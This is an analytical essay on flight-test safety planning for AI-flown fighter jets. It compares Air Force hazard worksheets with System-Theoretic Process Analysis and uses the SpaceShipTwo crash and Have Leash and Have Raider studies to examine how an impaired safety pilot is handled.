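Before a test flight, the team has to judge how likely each impairment is, how much harm it could do and how to prevent it. US Air Force testers record these judgements in a test hazard analysis, a set of worksheets, one for each hazard. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, traces the practice to a 1977 accident at Edwards. During a gun-firing test on an A-10, exhaust gas from the gun ignited and starved both engines of oxygen, and the pilot ejected. The team had taken no precautions against this, and commanders felt they had not known the risk.

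Montes, an Air Force flight test engineer, proposes replacing the worksheet with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), so he has a reason to stress its faults. He also describes how testers fill it in:

1. Name the hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident. It should come from the item under test or the way of testing it, not from ordinary flying.
2. List the causes, such as design faults, broken components, poor procedures, human error or weather.
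3. State the effect, such as death or the loss of the aircraft.
4. List minimizing procedures, which are precautions meant to stop a cause from producing the hazard.
5. List corrective actions, which the crew takes once the hazard has occurred.
6. Rate the severity and probability of the accident that could follow, assuming that the precautions and corrective actions work.

A board of senior engineers and pilots then reviews the worksheet and may change the rating. The worksheet is still in use at Edwards, where the 412th Test Wing (2023) lists it as Form 5000 in its safety rules.

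### The risk matrix

The ratings follow a US defence standard, MIL-STD-882, currently in version 882E with Change 1, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level. The numbers below are the standard's suggested ranges for the life of an item, and many organisations set their own.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
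|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fatal accident is catastrophic, so it can never rate below Medium on this matrix, but local rules can change the label. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex (AEDC), an Air Force test centre in Tennessee best known for wind tunnels, counts both Medium and Low on the standard matrix as "Low Risk". A hazard that could kill the crew can be "Low Risk" there if the reviewers think it improbable enough. Arnold's rule does not show how Edwards rated the X-62A.

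The risk rating also affects how closely reviewers examine a test. According to an older Flight Test Safety Committee description of Edwards practice, tests expected to be medium or high risk generally got a formal meeting where reviewers went through the plan page by page, while other plans usually just passed from one reviewer to the next. AEDC (2019) lists a change that let a squadron commander approve low-risk tests, which had previously needed approval from a more senior group commander. Lighter review saves time on routine tests, but fewer people may notice a rating that is too low.

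### A worksheet for an autonomous wingman

Montes reproduces the safety plan for a Test Pilot School project in which software flew a wingman aircraft in formation with a crewed lead jet. The plan at one point refers to the wingman aircraft as VISTA, now called the X-62A. It carried an evaluator pilot, who set up each test point, and a safety pilot, who could disengage the software by touching the controls.

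The plan's only hazard worksheet covers a mid-air collision and lists three causes: aircrew error, a software error, and the crews losing sight of each other. The team placed the collision in the most severe category but rated it "improbable". Its precautions included briefing every manoeuvre, flying the wingman at least 200 feet below the leader, and ending a rejoin if neither crew had seen the other by two nautical miles. The only corrective action was to carry out the appropriate emergency procedures.

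"Aircrew error" is too broad a cause to help much in choosing precautions. It could cover a saturated pilot who skips an altitude check, a fixated one who never looks away from the leader, and a disoriented one who rolls the wrong way. A briefing might help the first two a little. The height difference would protect even a pilot who did nothing, as long as the software maintained it, but software error is one of the other listed causes.

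The plan states elsewhere that the safety pilot will disengage the software and manoeuvre the aircraft if necessary, but the worksheet has no entry for a safety pilot who is unable to do so. Leaving out G-LOC was reasonable for gentle formation flying, but fixation and disorientation are known dangers of formation flying.

### A sample row for loss of consciousness

The entries below show how a team might fill in the worksheet for a safety pilot who passes out during an AI-commanded turn. The numbers in brackets link each precaution to a cause.

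| Part of the worksheet | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Safety pilot loses consciousness during a turn commanded by the AI agent |
| Causes | 1. Agent pulls hard without warning or holds the turn too long. 2. Agent pushes the nose down just before pulling. 3. Pilot strains late or badly. 4. G-suit fault, illness or fatigue. |
| Effect | Death of the crew and loss of the aircraft |
| Minimizing procedures | Limit peak G and its duration in software (1). Block hard pulls soon after a push (2). Warn the pilot before planned turns (1, 3). Fly warm-up turns by hand and check the G-suit (3, 4). |
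| Corrective actions | Second qualified pilot, if on board and conscious, takes control. Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft if it is about to hit the ground. |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Probability | Remote |
| Residual risk | Serious |

Pilot loss of consciousness deserves a worksheet because the test includes an agent that pulls G without warning. A team might leave it out because pilots also pass out in ordinary F-16 flying, and the worksheet is for hazards specific to the test. Montes notes that planners often disagree about which hazards need a worksheet and which belong in a general list of precautions.

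The usual corrective action, in which the safety pilot disengages the agent and recovers the aircraft, cannot appear in the pilot impairment row. A radio call to the safety pilot cannot appear either, unless someone else on board can respond. A single-seat Gripen E has no second pilot to take over, so automatic protection is the only corrective action left.

The probability is the weakest entry because the career surveys of G-LOC do not give the risk in a single turn. A board that chose "improbable" would lower the residual risk from Serious to Medium, which would count as "Low Risk" under Arnold's rule, without changing the flight.

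Experienced reviewers may catch a bad estimate, but this helps only if the rest of the board listens. A safety officer told Montes about a test in which a fighter was to drop two newly designed fuel tanks at once. He suggested planning for one tank sticking, but the board did not adopt his suggestion because the contractor had calculated that both would almost certainly drop. One stuck in flight, and the crew had no procedure for this, although the aircraft landed safely.

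### What "low risk" assumes

Gray told The Air Current that every AI flight test on the X-62A had been "low risk". His main reason was the aircraft's safety trips, which engineers had not changed when they installed the AI.

This is a good argument for testing unproven software. If the trips catch every dangerous command, the team does not need to know how good the agent is, and engineers can modify it without changing the risk. The argument is weaker for the person on board, because a limit chosen to protect the airframe may still let the agent hold a turn that makes the pilot pass out. A new version of the agent may also pull harder or with less warning while staying inside every limit.

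The rating also depends on the pilot being able to fly after a trip returns control to them. The system steadies the aircraft during this handover, and a fit pilot at a safe altitude has time to wait for that. But a steady aircraft can still be descending or flying towards another jet, and a confused pilot may not correct it in time.

Gray's baseline is ordinary F-16 flying, which is already demanding enough that pilots have passed out, become disoriented and flown into the ground. The comparison also has to account for the change in the pilot's job, because a safety pilot may have more spare attention than a pilot flying a dogfight by hand but less warning of each turn. No published data show which effect is larger, so Gray's rating may be too optimistic about the pilot even if it is right for the aircraft.

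A rating can also go out of date. The X-31 crashed on a flight rated low risk. In his slides for the Flight Test Safety Committee, Webber notes that the team did not change the mission rules when it fitted the unheated airspeed probe. The team also knew that the cockpit's open microphone worked poorly but did not consider it important enough to fix. Webber recommends planned pauses to update manuals and procedures, especially before experienced staff leave. An AI programme could also use a pause to check whether the latest agent manoeuvres differently enough to change the pilot's risk.

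### Coding human factors after an accident

Accident records are one possible source for the causes and probabilities on a worksheet. US military investigators classify human contributions to accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Montes says became a requirement in 2009. It covers four levels: the organisation, supervision, the conditions that made an error more likely, and the unsafe act. The conditions include separate codes for fixation, task saturation and spatial disorientation.

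Safety staff can use the codes to count how often each problem appears in accidents and to direct training towards the common ones. Planners whose worksheet lists only "aircrew error" could also use the codes as a reminder to consider each impairment separately.

However, investigators do not apply the codes very consistently. The original system had 147 codes with long but vague descriptions, and different groups analysing the same accidents agreed only about 60% of the time. Cutting the list to 109 codes improved agreement very little, according to research that Montes cites. In the M2-F2 crash, for example, one investigator could code Peterson's late lowering of the landing gear as task saturation, another could emphasise his attention to the helicopter, and a third could blame disorientation from the rolling.

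Accident files cannot give the probability that a safety pilot will fail, even if every case is coded perfectly. Calculating that probability requires the number of times safety pilots had to intervene, including the times they succeeded, and accident files contain mostly failures. Most of the pilots in the files were also flying by hand. For both reasons, thirty cases of fixation and ten of disorientation would not show that a safety pilot is three times as likely to become fixated as disoriented.

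### Estimating human error before a flight

Human reliability analysis tries to fill this gap by giving each task an error probability in advance. Idaho National Laboratory developed one such method, SPAR-H, for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst starts with a standard error rate and multiplies it by factors for the conditions:

> error probability = standard rate × factor for time × factor for stress × factor for complexity × ...

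The standard error rate is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The other factors are experience, procedures, equipment design, fitness and how the organisation works.

Suppose a safety pilot has to work out whether an AI agent's turn is dangerous. Barely adequate time multiplies the error rate by 10 and high stress by 2, so the estimate is 0.01 × 10 × 2, or 20%. If the analyst also judges the problem highly complex, another factor of 5 would bring it to 100%. To avoid impossible results, SPAR-H uses a different formula when three or more factors are unfavourable:

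> error probability = (standard rate × combined factor) ÷ (standard rate × (combined factor − 1) + 1)

A combined factor of 100 gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50%. If the analyst calls the problem only moderately complex, the complexity factor is 2 and the estimate falls to 29%. Reasonable analysts could easily disagree about which description fits a neural network's behaviour.

The method is more useful for comparing test plans than for predicting failures. It suggests that giving the pilot enough time to diagnose the problem should help more than modestly reducing stress, which fits the evidence on intervention times. But its error rates come from other work, especially in power plants, where operators often have minutes to respond. It also gives an unfit person an error probability of 100%, which is correct for an unconscious pilot, but the analyst still has to estimate how often the pilot will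 be unconscious.

Testing the estimate would take many interventions. A team would need about 300 successful interventions in a row to show with 95% confidence that a safety pilot fails less than once in 100 attempts. The 2023 dogfights included no interventions. Simulators could provide enough, but pilots who face a fault in every session soon learn to expect one, so their results would probably overstate how well they would perform in flight.

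### When one manoeuvre defeats two protections

Good estimates for the pilot and the safety trip can still give a bad answer when a team combines them. The chance that both fail is:

> P(both fail) = P(trip fails) × P(pilot fails, given that the trip has failed)

Planners may use the pilot's average failure rate for the last term, but this is correct only if a trip failure does not make the pilot more likely to fail. The figures below are illustrative and apply to each manoeuvre that requires the trip to act.

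| Assumption | Trip fails | Pilot fails when the trip has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The manoeuvre that defeats the trip disables the pilot half the time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

The second result is fifty times worse. For example, a long, hard turn towards the ground might stay just inside every limit that triggers a trip and also drain blood from the pilot's head. In the A-10 accident that led to the hazard worksheet, two failures similarly shared a cause. Two engines seldom fail together by chance, but gas from the aircraft's gun stopped both.

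The pilot's average performance would barely reveal the problem. In 100,000 such manoeuvres, the trip fails 100 times. The pilot also fails in one of those 100 cases if the failures are independent, and in 50 if the manoeuvre disables the pilot in half of them. The pilot fails about 1,000 times in total either way, so the 49 extra failures would be hard to notice. To find the problem, a team has to look at what the pilot was experiencing in the few cases when the trip failed.

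Training the pilot to be more reliable in ordinary conditions would not solve the problem. If the pilot's usual failure rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the estimate that assumes the two protections fail independently would improve tenfold, to 1 in a million. The estimate that accounts for a manoeuvre affecting both protections would stay at about 1 in 2,000, because better training does not help an unconscious pilot. Limiting that manoeuvre would reduce the risk more.

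The risk matrix may also hide the difference. For a single manoeuvre, both results fall in the standard's "remote" range, which spans a factor of 1,000. Over a programme with 50 such manoeuvres, the chance of at least one double failure is about 1 in 2,000 if the failures are independent and 1 in 40 if they are not. For a catastrophic accident, the matrix rates the first risk Serious and the second High. A worksheet should therefore state whether its probability applies to one manoeuvre, one flight or the whole programme.

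### SpaceShipTwo

The crash of SpaceShipTwo shows what can happen when a hazard analysis assumes that the crew will act correctly. The rocket plane, which Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California on 31 October 2014, about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, survived with serious injuries.

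SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a tail section that rotated upwards to slow and steady the craft as it re-entered the atmosphere. Locks kept the feather down during the climb. Alsbury was supposed to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound, when the air would help hold the feather down. Near the speed of sound, the air could force it up. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) reconstructs the flight from cockpit video and data sent to the ground.

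| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | The rocket motor starts. |
| 7.8 | Alsbury calls out Mach 0.8, as planned. |
| 9.3 | He says "unlocking" and starts to move the lock handle at about Mach 0.82. |
| 10.4 | The locks open. |
| 11.5 | The feather starts to rise without a command. |
| 13 | The craft starts to break up. |
| 23 to 26 | SpaceShipTwo would probably have reached Mach 1.4. |

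Alsbury had three tasks to perform from memory during the climb: call out Mach 0.8, read out the trim setting as Siebold adjusted it, and unlock the feather. If the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, less than 3 seconds after Mach 1.4, a warning would appear, and if it was still locked at Mach 1.8, the crew would have to abort the flight. Four days earlier, Alsbury had unlocked it late in the simulator and received that warning. The NTSB thought he might have been anxious to avoid an abort. Siebold was also too busy to cross-check the speed for unlocking.

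Alsbury was an experienced test pilot and had completed 112 simulator runs since August. But the simulator did not move, so it could not reproduce the vibration and acceleration of powered flight, neither of which he had felt for 18 months. It also did not show what would happen if someone unlocked the feather too early. The NTSB concluded that high workload, including time pressure and these unfamiliar forces, had made an error more likely.

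Scaled's engineers had recognised that an uncommanded feather movement would be catastrophic. They analysed the risk with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. They assumed that the crew would unlock the feather at the right time. After that, the feather could rise by itself only if both its left and right actuators failed. The calculated probability met the company's target of one in a million, so the engineers decided that no further protection was necessary.

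Neither actuator malfunctioned, but after the co-pilot unlocked early, the two together could not resist the force of the air. If, for illustration, a co-pilot made this mistake once in 1,000 flights, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000 per flight, however reliable the actuators were.

The team's test pilots, engineers and managers knew that unlocking the feather near the speed of sound could be catastrophic, although the pilots' handbook did not warn about it. On an earlier powered flight, the unlocked feather had briefly moved about 0.8 degrees as the craft slowed through that speed range.

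Scaled's assumption had seemed acceptable because aviation guidance allowed engineers to treat correct crew action as certain if they had evaluated the task and found it reasonable. The NTSB objected that Scaled had not tested this task rigorously enough, and that the speed for unlocking had changed from one powered flight to the next. In 2013, the FAA noticed that the analysis did not meet the agency's rules on human error. It issued a waiver that Scaled had not requested, without checking whether the company's precautions would work.

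The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against the possibility that a single human error could be catastrophic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Virgin Galactic crash* quotes NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt as saying the company "put all their eggs in the basket of the pilots doing it correctly".

A safety plan for an AI-flown jet can make the same assumption by relying on the safety pilot to disengage the agent. Alsbury was conscious, qualified and well practised, but still made a fatal mistake under high workload. A safety pilot could also fail by doing nothing, so the hazard analysis needs to cover missed interventions as well as wrong ones.

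The NTSB favours changing the design over relying on training. A mechanical lock could have stopped Alsbury from moving the handle too early, and a message could have shown him when it was safe. Requiring both pilots to agree before unlocking would have given the crew a chance to catch the error. In the sample row for G-LOC, the software limit on peak G should likewise take priority over straining practice, because the limit still works if the safety pilot reacts late.

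## Tracing pilot impairment with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Both of SpaceShipTwo's feather actuators were working when it broke up. Scaled's fault tree covered part failures, but the accident began when a person gave a command too early. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind as well as those that start with a broken part. The analyst looks for commands, from a person or a computer, that would be unsafe in a particular situation.

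System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits a safety pilot's job, which consists mostly of giving one command, to take control, at the right moment. But the analyst still has to think of the case where the pilot cannot give that command. Two STPA studies of autonomous wingman tests include the possibility that a safety pilot may be impaired, but neither deals adequately with one who is unconscious.

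### From losses to requirements

An STPA of a flight test goes roughly like this:

1. List the losses the team wants to prevent, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or missing test data.
2. Identify the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. Flying too close to another aircraft is one.
3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can command each part of the system and what information comes back.
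4. Go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or holds it for the wrong length of time.
5. Write causal scenarios that explain why a controller might do this.
6. Write requirements that would prevent each scenario or limit the harm.

McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, recommend writing each unsafe control action as a sentence that names the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. For the fast wingman, the sentence might be "The safety pilot takes control too late when the wingman is closing at 50 feet per second, so the aircraft come too close." This is more useful than "aircrew error" because the team can work out how late is too late and what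 might delay the pilot.

### The pilot's mental model

In STPA, every controller acts on a model of the thing it controls. A computer's model may be an estimate of speed and position, while a pilot's is a mental model, which can be wrong or out of date. Lang wrongly thought the X-31's probe had a working heater. The crew of the TriStar near Miami thought the autopilot was still holding 2,000 feet after it had stopped doing so.

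Bad information can have the same effect. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fault in which the cockpit display fails to show that a safety trip has returned control to the pilot. The pilot may then leave the controls alone, believing the software is still flying.

Montes thought STPA gave analysts too little guidance on people, so he extended it. His version, STPA-RC, has the analyst examine what information reaches the person, whether they notice it, how they understand it, what they decide and whether they can carry out the decision. The analyst then considers the workspace, differences between people, and outside influences such as training and procedures.

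Distinguishing the information available to a pilot from what the pilot notices is useful for analyzing target fixation, because a second altitude display would do little for a pilot who is staring at the leader.

Montes also asks how people know that the system has received a command. A pilot may feel a switch click and assume they now have control, but the click only confirms that the switch moved. The cockpit should therefore show separately that the aircraft has accepted the change.

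The analysis of mental models also includes motives that better instruments would not change, such as a safety pilot's wish not to spoil the test.

Megan France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for Humans*, presents a more compact extension. The analyst considers how the person chose an action, what they believed about the system and its surroundings, and how they formed or updated those beliefs. This would be easier to use in a short planning meeting, but a team might need other prompts to remember to consider illness or high G.

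Mental models help explain distraction, task saturation, fixation and disorientation, but they are less useful for G-LOC because an unconscious pilot has no beliefs to correct. A pilot with A-LOC may understand the situation perfectly but be unable to move. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the pilot can act, as well as what the pilot believes.

### Have Leash and scenario 12

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, their hypothetical test of neural-network formation flight. Run time assurance keeps the wingman away from the leader and inside the test range. The safety pilot backs up both functions.

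Before analysing individual commands, the team interviewed people involved in such tests and listed 14 "common cause scenarios", or conditions that could lead to one or more hazards. In Scenario 12, the pilot's capabilities "are compromised in some way". Its examples are the five impairments in this report: distraction, task saturation, target fixation, G-LOC and spatial disorientation. In the distraction example, the team specifically identified the autonomous aircraft's behaviour as something that could draw the pilot's attention away.

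Hobbs and colleagues link scenario 12 to five of their six hazards but do not explain each link. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Hazard | Linked to scenario 12 | How an impaired pilot might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Too close to another aircraft or terrain | Yes | A pilot fixated on the leader misses the photography aircraft. |
| H2: Loss of control | Yes | A disoriented pilot takes over and stalls the jet. |
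| H3: Leaving the permitted airspace | Yes | A saturated pilot skips a check of the range boundary. |
| H4: Manoeuvring too hard for the pilot or aircraft | Yes | An unconscious pilot cannot end a long, hard turn. |
| H5: Losing recorded data | No | None, because the recorder does not need the pilot. |
| H6: Failing to carry out the planned test | Yes | A disoriented pilot stops a test point that was going well. |

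H4 can both cause impairment and result from it, since a turn that makes the pilot pass out may then continue with nobody to stop it. An analyst who follows the links only from impairment to hazard would miss this loop.

The plan also gives the pilot work that the software does not cover. Between 100 and 300 feet from the leader, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. The network learns to respect this soft constraint in training, but run time assurance does not enforce it. A wingman closing at 50 feet per second would break it immediately. The pilot would then have to decide whether to intervene, but a saturated pilot may not notice the violation.

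### What happens to scenario 12 in the detailed analysis

The detailed tables should turn a general concern about impairment into a requirement that engineers can implement and test. Hobbs and colleagues number the signals inside the wingman. Signal W5 carries the pilot's flying commands to a control selector, which passes either those or the autonomy's commands to the aircraft. They found five unsafe control actions for W5.

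| Pilot's flying command | Cause considered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command | The pilot is incapacitated or slow to react, for example because the autonomy's flying is physically stressful. | RL2.W5.1: Check your health before flight, and end autonomous control early if you suspect a reasonable chance of impairment. |
| Command that brings the aircraft too close | The pilot has lost sight of the leader. | RL2.W5.2: Keep the leader in sight, or intervene if you lose sight long enough to risk a collision. |
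| No command when one is needed | A fault blocks the signal. | RL2.W5.3: Make the signal as reliable as possible, probably with two to four separate paths. |
| Command given too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the leader. | RL2.W5.4: End the test if you become distracted or lose sight for too long. |
| Command given too early | The pilot does not know the software's safety limits well enough. | RL2.W5.5: Cover these limits in every briefing. |

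The biggest omission is in the row for a pilot who gives no command. The only cause listed is a fault between the pilot and the control selector. Four separate signal paths would protect against a broken wire, but they would not help if the pilot were unconscious and sent nothing.

The analysis lists incapacitation only as a cause of an unsafe command. An unconscious pilot could slump against the stick, but giving no command is the more obvious result. Each requirement follows from the cause listed beside it, so if the team had listed G-LOC as a reason for giving no command, it would have had to look for a protection that works without the pilot.

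RL2.W5.1 and RL2.W5.4 also depend on pilots recognising their own impairment. A health check before take-off can catch illness or poor sleep. In flight, a pilot may notice nausea, tiredness or a conflict between the instruments and their sense of balance. But a fixated pilot by definition does not notice other things, most disorientation accidents involve pilots who do not know they are disoriented, and G-LOC may occur without warning.

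RL2.W5.4 is especially awkward because pilots who realise they are distracted have already begun to recover. The requirement therefore works best after the worst of the lapse has passed. It could still prevent a second lapse, but something else has to interrupt the first.

Scenario 12 is missing from the W5 table. It appears in only three rows of the appendix, which concern radio messages from the leader that are unnecessary, too long or too early and might distract the pilots. Those rows are reasonable, but they cover a small part of the original scenario.

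The analysis is also unevenly detailed. Hobbs and colleagues wrote 42 numbered requirements for information from the leader to the wingman and only five for the pilot's flying commands. Many of the 42 repeat the same checks for different data, such as speed, position and fuel, so the totals exaggerate the difference, but the analysis still covers wrong fuel readings more explicitly than a safety pilot losing consciousness.

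### The missing switch-over signal

The pilot needs two signals, W9 and W5, to take control. The pilot sends W9 to the envelope protection monitor, which is responsible for safety trips, to request control. The monitor then sets the control selector to use the pilot's flying commands, which arrive on W5. Unless a trip or fault has already switched control, commands on W5 have no effect until the pilot sends W9.

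The appendix has no table for W9. The analysis of the monitor covers a case where the pilot asks for control and the monitor does not respond, but no table covers a safety pilot who fails to ask.

W9 is one of several signals with no table in the appendix, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as work in progress. The omission does not show that they would have approved a flight without considering W9, but a team that copied the published tables into its own safety plan would also leave it out.

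The gap also affects four requirements elsewhere in the appendix, under which control returns to the safety pilot by default when a component fails or sends no signal. Like a safety trip, this default works only if the pilot is fit to fly.

Other people can try to stop the test, but in the diagram they depend heavily on the same pilot. The control room and the leader can speak to the wingman's crew, and an engineer on board can turn off the network, but the pilot is the only person in the diagram who sends flying commands. A second safety pilot could take over if the aircraft carried one, though the diagram shows no separate signal for that person.

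### Worked extension: the missing rows for W9

The table below is an illustrative extension of the analysis by Hobbs and colleagues, not part of it. It applies scenario 12 to the request for control to find requirements that still work when the pilot is impaired. The table treats W9 as a single button press, so it has no row for holding the button too long.

| Unsafe control action | Scenario | Possible requirement |
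|---|---|---|
| The pilot does not request control while the agent holds a hard descending turn. [H1, H4] | The turn has caused G-LOC or A-LOC. | Software ends the turn at a limit based on the pilot's tolerance, then flies a safe path until someone deliberately takes control. |
| The pilot does not request control as a third aircraft approaches. [H1] | The pilot is fixated on the leader. | Another qualified person can command a breakaway without going through the pilot. |
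| The pilot requests control too late to preserve separation. [H1] | The pilot is distracted or saturated and checks the closing speed late. | The system ends the approach while there is still time for a slow response. |
| The pilot requests control when the agent is flying safely. [H1, H2, H6] | The pilot is disoriented and feels a bank that does not exist. | The cockpit shows the true attitude clearly, and collision avoidance stays on after the takeover. |
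| The pilot requests control but gives no useful flying command. [H1, H2, H3] | The pilot passes out just after pressing the button, or a jerking arm presses it during G-LOC. | The system detects that nobody is flying and starts a safe manoeuvre. |

The last row shows why W5 and W9 need analysing together. A successful request for control could make the situation worse by removing a working agent and leaving nobody in its place. Checking for a missing W5 signal would not be enough to detect this, because an untouched stick would presumably still send a neutral command.

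Checking whether the pilot responds is also difficult because it takes time. If the system asks the pilot to press a button and waits three seconds for a reply, that might work during a dive from high altitude, but it would use most of the four seconds the fast wingman takes to reach its separation limit. When another aircraft is close, the system would have to act on distance and closing speed without first checking whether the pilot was conscious.

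Each new requirement needs its own analysis. A pilot talking to the control room might fail to press the button, which would trigger an unnecessary breakaway towards the photography aircraft. A command from another person could arrive just as the pilot begins a recovery, so the team would have to decide which command takes priority and show everyone who is in control.

### Have Raider: STPA against a conventional plan

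Montes had already tried STPA on a real test, the autonomous wingman project whose collision worksheet he reproduces. Hobbs and colleagues identify the project as Have Raider. Test Pilot School students wrote its conventional safety plan, and Montes wrote a second plan using STPA for comparison. He read the students' technical material but did not look at their safety precautions until he had finished.

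| | Students' conventional plan | Montes's STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes or unsafe control actions | 3 causes | 392 unsafe control actions |
| Precautions | 13 | 46 |
| Actions once a hazard occurs | 1 | 8 |
| Separate actions after an accident | None | 7 |
| Preparation time | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Length | 23 pages | 32 pages |

One broad cause in the conventional plan, such as aircrew error, could cover dozens of STPA's 392 unsafe control actions, so the count does not mean that STPA found over a hundred times as much danger. Some of the actions were also part of ordinary flying, and Montes thought a more formal method could have combined others.

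Of the 46 precautions, 28 had no equivalent in the students' plan, and these are better evidence of the method's value. One concerned the control panel on which the pilot entered the height difference between the aircraft. Pilots might forget an extra zero that the panel needed, which would reduce a planned safety buffer of 600 feet to 60. Montes's plan therefore had the pilot read the setting aloud to the safety pilot.

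He also found that the lead pilot could press a button to request a new formation position without getting confirmation that the wingman had received the request. The lead pilot might then expect the wingman to move when it was holding its position. His solution was a radio check between the crews. Neither problem requires a component to fail, so an analysis focused on failures could easily miss them.

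Montes's plan also had a gap, because it gave heights only above sea level. The students required all testing to stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground, which mattered because some routes passed near mountains. Reviewing both plans together would have caught more than using either alone.

Montes's treatment of pilot impairment has a stranger gap, because he wrote "None" under the plan's heading for special physiological considerations. Gentle formation flying may not need precautions against G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC), but it can certainly cause fixation or disorientation. Montes was well aware that test flying could overwhelm a pilot's body, and he dedicated the thesis partly to Cooley, the test pilot killed in the 2009 F-22 crash.

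The plan includes an emergency mode that would give the evaluator pilot full control of the aircraft if the safety pilot were incapacitated, but this mode appears under actions to take after an accident. Before an accident, the actions for a loss of separation, a dangerous approach to terrain or a loss of control rely heavily on the safety pilot disengaging the software and recovering the jet.

Moving the emergency mode into the earlier list would be an easy improvement. The crew would also need a way to recognise incapacitation, such as an unanswered call, and practice in changing control quickly.

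Montes then asked test professionals to compare the plans, and eight completed the survey. Six found the STPA plan easier to understand, seven found it more informative, and seven found it easier to put into practice. Their more detailed answers showed a less clear preference on ease of use, especially those from the experienced testers.

The participants knew that Montes had written the STPA plan, and he had spent most of the briefing explaining it. But three of them had helped write the conventional plan and still preferred his in every direct comparison. The survey is encouraging evidence that testers would accept STPA, but it does not show that using it prevents accidents.

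### Other flight tests

McCafferty and Bumgardner collected five earlier applications of STPA to flight testing, including a Boeing automated test manoeuvre, crosswind take-offs, and teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The closest to an X-62A test is Bowers and Thomas's 2023 analysis of an aircraft controlled by a neural network.

McCafferty and Bumgardner's own case was a remotely piloted 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320 at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Up to four people worked in its ground station, but only one had the main flight controls. The team analysed 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions.

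Several of these resemble a safety pilot's mistakes. The operator might leave the autopilot on as the aircraft approaches a dangerous condition, or turn it off while it is safely collecting data. The autopilot might also disengage when the operator is not ready to fly, for instance if someone knocks a switch while changing seats.

One precaution for the last case was that the operator "will be prepared to take control at all times". This has the same weakness as RL2.W5.4, because it requires the operator to avoid the problem without providing a way to do so. The team also took two stronger precautions, banning seat changes during flight and having another operator watch the control mode and report unexpected changes.

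The team also corrected mistakes about the aircraft while building the control structure. They had assumed that one unit was a controller, but learned in a discussion with the design engineers that it was only a network switch. Safety pilots could benefit from joining such discussions before flying with a new agent, because a wrong mental model is harder to correct during a dogfight.

McCafferty and Bumgardner advise against listing unsafe control actions that depend on several failures happening together. This kept their list manageable, but the rule would be risky for an AI-flown fighter. A team might reject "the agent turns too hard and the pilot is unconscious" as two failures, although the turn could cause the G-LOC. The team should check for a shared cause before applying the rule.

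### Long lists and missed scenarios

STPA can produce more material than a test team has time to use. If a review board spent five minutes on each of the 392 unsafe control actions Montes identified, it would need almost 33 hours. Montes estimated that a well-prepared team could do his 60 hours of work in about 40, still four times as long as the conventional plan took. McCafferty and Bumgardner also needed 10 to 15 hours of study before they felt comfortable using the method.

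That time is easier to justify for a new kind of agent than for a small change to a familiar test. Teams can also reuse the control structure and update only the affected parts, but an updated agent that turns harder can make the test more dangerous without changing that structure.

A long list can still miss an important case, because STPA depends on the people doing it. Hobbs and colleagues named all five impairments but did not trace them to the pilot's flying commands. Montes wrote "None" under physiological considerations, even though his own method prompts analysts to consider health, fatigue and physical forces. Hobbs and colleagues drew on his earlier analysis, but their tables omit his emergency mode for an incapacitated safety pilot.

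A table with the five impairments as rows and the pilot's essential commands as columns could help the team catch such omissions. The team would fill in every cell or explain why it does not apply. For W9, the G-LOC cell would have been empty. Someone who did not write the original analysis should do the check, because the original analysts may assume they have already covered the problem.

### Ranking unsafe control actions

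STPA does not assign probabilities, a choice McCafferty and Bumgardner defend because numbers can give a false sense of accuracy. Leaving out probabilities also kept their team from dismissing an error as one an operator would never make. They looked for circumstances in which the error might seem reasonable.

This avoids the invented precision of some human error probabilities, but a commander still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and engineers cannot fix everything first. Montes left the method for proposing an overall risk level to future work, although he suggested that leaders could rank the possible accidents by severity.

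Severity alone would not separate the entries very well, since many of them can end in a fatal crash. A safety pilot's team could also consider whether another protection remains and how much time it has to act. A possible ranking for the W9 extension would be:

| Priority | Unsafe control action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | An unconscious pilot does not request control in a low dive. | The crash could be fatal, and the usual human backup has gone. |
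| High | A saturated pilot requests control too late near the leader. | A collision could be fatal, but an automatic limit might still prevent it. |
| Lower | A disoriented pilot stops a safe test point at high altitude with no traffic nearby. | The team probably loses data, and the pilot has time to correct a bad recovery. |

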